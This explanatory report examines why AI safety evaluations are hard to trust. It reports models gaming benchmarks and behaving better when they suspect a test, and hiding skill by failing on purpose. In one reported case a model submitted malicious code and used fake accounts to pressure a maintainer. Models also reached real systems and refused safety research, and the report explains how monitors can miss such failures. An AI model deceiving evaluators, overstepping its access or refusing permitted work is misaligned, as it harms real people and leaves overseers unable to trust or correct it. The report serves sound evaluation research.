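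The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Anthropic's own figure, from November, is lower because it counts only cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge then decided whether this had happened (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The judge found it in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

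Testers can't rely on a model to disclose when it suspects it is being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports older AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

In the worst case, awareness makes a test nearly useless. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of trials and behaves perfectly in all of them. Then 1,000 trials without a failure include only 40 informative ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't. But cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction.

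A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

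On peralice's full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose flaws nobody had planted, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often. If so, Fable 5.2, the newer model, has mostly learned to avoid recognisable traps. This closely resembles a chess engine that has improved on the test suite but not in games, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

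XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

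### When the people are real

Awareness can also make behaviour worse, because a model that treats everything as simulated may take actions it would otherwise avoid. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

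Nine in 43 is 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. A failure that is very rare across all uses of a model can evidently be common in one kind of situation, and evaluators won't see it in an average over ordinary requests.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reproduced the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent faults. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that misbehaves because it wrongly believes it is in a simulation will do the same in the real world whenever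 it makes that mistake, but good behaviour from a model that suspects a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the real world.

Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

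A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The first search therefore gives a rate of one in 47,000, and the larger scan gives a rate of one in 120 million. Neither rate is the chance that a model will do this in workplace use, because the 141,000 transcripts came from tests that asked the model to break into systems, and most of the 481 million gave it no opportunity to do so.

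Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further search for models exploiting flaws in their *sandbox*, the environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Automated monitors checked recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, they found no model that had broken out to outside systems. They did find models using configuration mistakes, but without compromising anything outside. These results are as much evidence that the sandbox worked as that the models behaved well.

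### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, a claim Anthropic supports partly with its alignment tests. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

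In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

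These two judgments are compatible. If a model lacks the skill to carry out a catastrophic plan, its intentions matter less, and a tester can measure skill without knowing what the model would do unobserved. The model could still hide its skill by failing on purpose, so this argument depends heavily on Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. The argument also fails once models are skilled enough to carry out such a plan, and any judgment that they are safe must then rely on the weak evidence about alignment.

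METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI automates research and development. It found that a staff survey gave little evidence either way and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that catastrophic risk was low. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. By November, METR had reviewed Anthropic's August report on the same risk. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

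Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### One agent and a team

Most alignment tests examine a single model, but companies increasingly use several agents together. A good result for one agent doesn't guarantee a good result for the team.

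A team of agents can miss a problem more often than a single agent would if its members act like people in groups, who often leave a problem for somebody else to deal with. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Suppose one agent working alone notices a problem 60% of the time and misses it 40% of the time. Five agents checking independently at that same rate would all miss it only 1% of the time. But if each agent's rate falls to 10% in a team, the five together miss the problem 59% of the time. The team does worse than the single agent whenever the individual rate falls below about 17%.

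A tester therefore has to evaluate the arrangement that a company will really use, including who is responsible for what.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested this by extracting the main common factor from models' scores on general benchmarks and correlating it with their scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores had a strong positive correlation with general ability. A developer could therefore "safetywash" by presenting ordinary progress as progress in safety.

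The scoring rule can make a safety score track general ability even when the topic is well chosen. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence gets a better score, 0.10, although only the first model is well calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores followed general ability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

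A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with ability. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous medical answers, which makes its users safer. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence of a separate property, such as honesty or restraint. General benchmarks have the same problem of construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap*, whose search ran to 2026, recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and the developer's openness separately, and does so in its own comparison of ten models.

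### Biology questions and laboratory work

Developers also test whether a model could help someone misuse biology. These tests are meant to predict what people can do with the model's help, and a high score is a bad result. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, Götting and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

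Researchers at Active Site (2026) then tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with ordinary internet resources only. About four people with the models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about five of the others (6.6%). Access to a model that outscored experts on questions evidently did not make beginners competent in the laboratory.

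The trial is much weaker evidence that models gave no help. So few people finished that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a nearly statistically significant difference. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The average novice may also be the wrong person to study, because the danger comes from the few people who are both capable and determined.

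The models in that trial are now more than a year old. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a Mythos 5.2 exercise with teams that included experts. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. In the two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but software developers have misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to give such answers less weight. The exercise also ended with written plans, so it did not test whether the teams could carry them out in a laboratory.

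### The case for narrow tests

Narrow tests still have advantages that fuller measures lack. A question set costs little, gives every model the same items, and can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. A model that only answers questions also can't damage anything during the test.

Narrow tests are most convincing when the skill they measure is necessary for the harm. If a model can't answer basic questions about a dangerous procedure, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through it, unless it is failing on purpose. A low score can therefore justify skipping an expensive trial. A high score proves less because the harm may also require manual skill, materials and time, so it is a reason to run the trial.

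One confirmed case shows that a model is capable of a behaviour, while a thousand clean trials only put an upper limit of 0.3% on how often it occurs. A count of bad results may also be too low. When UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, it treated the number of cases detected as a lower bound, because the monitor could miss some.

### Simulations, staged release and incident reports

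A realistic simulation gives a model a whole job in a convincing setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to help with some of the research. A test that counted only sabotage would have missed these refusals, which can also hold up safety work.

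Realism makes a simulation more informative and sometimes more dangerous. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers would have it. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. Cutting off the internet is safer still, but it makes the task less like real work and may make the test easier to recognise.

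In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users, watches for problems and then expands access. The tasks are real, and the number of uses soon exceeds that of any test. But the developer has to notice the failures. If monitoring detects a share d of them, n uses without a detected failure give a limit of about

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

With 100,000 uses and perfect monitoring, the limit is about one in 33,000. If monitoring catches a tenth of the failures, the limit rises to one in 3,300. AISI's December results are worrying because several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Staged release is also a poor way to learn about irreversible harms.

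The first stage usually happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Incident reports describe events with real consequences, so the realism of the setting is not in dispute. However, they rarely include a reliable count of the opportunities for an incident, and companies that search harder will report more incidents. A short list may mean that the model is safe or that the company searched poorly. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, although the incident dated from January.

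An incident can still become a good narrow test, just as a chess programmer can save the position where a bug occurred and use it to test the engine again. Järviniemi and colleagues could run Mythos 5 and other models through copies of the July incident repeatedly without involving a real maintainer. When a chess engine stops blundering in the saved position, the programmer has at least fixed that bug. A model's good behavior in the copy is weaker evidence, because the model may have improved or may have noticed that the incident is a copy.
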